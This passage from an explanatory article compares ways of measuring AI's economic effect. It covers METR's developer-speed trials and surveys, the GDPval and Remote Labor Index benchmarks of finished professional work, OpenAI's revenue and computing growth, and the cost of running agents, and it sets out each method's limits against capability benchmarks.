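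METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The sample was also unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR still considers surveys useful because they are quick and can cover work that no experiment has timed. But it gave little weight to the polls behind Anthropic's twelvefold figure, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae.

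The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. These figures mostly show what people believed in one spring, because respondents were recalling the first and guessing the last, even though together they look like a steady trend in a meaningful unit.

### Finished jobs

Other researchers test whether AI can deliver work that a client or employer would accept, instead of measuring speed. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, takes its tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy and picked the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages in each. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing, and supplied a finished example of each. The full set has 1,320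 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average.

Graders from the same occupation compare the model's work with the professional's without knowing which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. If a model were exactly as good as the professionals and 10% of comparisons were ties, it would win 45% and score 55%.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects include animations, architectural plans and video games, and took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

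| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals' accounts of their own work | Completed freelance projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Best score at release | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus, an AI agent) |

The two tests came out a month apart, and both measure finished professional work. GDPval's results could suggest that AI had nearly caught up with professionals, while the results on freelance projects could suggest that it could do almost nothing they are paid for. The freelance projects were longer, and many required video, sound or three-dimensional models, which agents handled badly. GDPval also gives the model all the information it needs at the start, whereas professionals often have to find out what a client wants.

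OpenAI reported GDPval scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The 2.5% result on the Remote Labor Index is more than a year old, so it doesn't measure today's agents.

GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores are both percentages, so they have a ceiling. Once a model's work beats the professional's on nearly every task, GDPval can't measure further improvement. The ceiling may be lower in practice, because human graders agreed with each other only about 71% of the time. Artificial Analysis avoids the ceiling by comparing models' answers to GDPval tasks with one another and calculating Elo ratings, but these ratings no longer compare models with a professional. Remote Labor Index scores started near the floor, with Manus succeeding on 6 of the 240 projects, and at that level a few projects decide the score.

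The freelance projects also have prices, so the index can report earnings. Manus would have earned $1,720 out of more than $140,000, or about 1%. This is lower than the 2.5% of projects it completed because those projects were cheaper than average. But earnings are still a share of a fixed total, and adding higher-priced projects would raise that total without changing what an agent can do.

### Revenue and prices

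Revenue has no fixed upper limit, and it reflects what customers choose to buy with their own money. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported the company's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) and the electrical power of its computing capacity.

| Year | Annualised revenue | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 gigawatts |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 gigawatts |
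| 2025 | More than $20 billion | 1.9 gigawatts |

OpenAI's revenue grew remarkably regularly, roughly tripling each year, or doubling about every seven and a half months. But its computing capacity grew at the same rate, with about $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt in all three years. The revenue trend could therefore reflect how fast OpenAI built or rented data centres. Better models surely helped it find customers for that capacity, but we can't separate the two effects from these figures.

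Revenue growth also doesn't match other measures of capability. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, revenue grew about tenfold, while the longest time horizon on METR's revised task suite grew 89-fold. The two can differ because a company's sales depend on much besides what its models can do. Many customers take years to change how they work, a new coding product can make an existing model far more useful, and free users bring in little money however good the answers they get.

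Competition can reduce revenue while capability rises. If a rival releases an equally good model and OpenAI has to halve its prices, its revenue falls by a quarter even if customers use the model 50% more. On a revenue chart this looks like a setback for AI, even though customers are better off.

Prices are useful for the narrower question of whether AI is cheap enough to replace paid work. Ord points out that if the cost of running agents grows faster than their time horizons, part of the progress on METR's chart comes from higher spending. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, answers that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer.

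That makes cost a weak objection to the trend, but the saving is smaller than 97%. If a company tries the model first and has people redo the half that fails, it pays 53% of the original cost (3% for the model and 50% for the people), plus the cost of checking. The saving here depends much more on the model's reliability than on its price.

### Fewer steps, but later

These measures require fewer assumptions than benchmarks do. To infer an economic effect from a point on Epoch AI's index, a reader has to know what the index measures, how that relates to real work, and whether companies will use the AI. A trial of working speed removes most of those assumptions, and revenue removes nearly all of them for the question of what customers will pay. These measures also catch failures that benchmarks miss. In early 2025, the models in METR's first trial had time horizons of up to an hour on clean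 tasks, yet using them slowed experienced developers down.

Trials of working speed are slow and expensive. The first took about 490 hours of developers' time, or about $74,000 at $150 an hour, to produce a single estimate. METR started the second in August 2025 and reported it in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was already out. Researchers can run a new model on a benchmark within days and can often retest old models, but they can't go back to 2023 to time developers who had never used an AI agent.

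The strongest reason not to rely on money, working speed and finished jobs alone is that people can record these effects only after someone has used the capability. Anthropic's recent acceleration appeared partly in unreleased models, which had brought in no revenue from customers. A government that wants to know whether models can help attackers break into computer systems needs an answer before there are victims to count. For that purpose, an early, rough test score is more useful than an exact figure for the damage a year later.

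Working speed and finished jobs are better evidence of whether AI has already changed software development than any capability index, even if the estimates are rough. AI companies' success rates on their own research tasks fall between these two kinds of measure. They concern real work, and companies can publish them every few months, but outsiders have to trust the companies' records.
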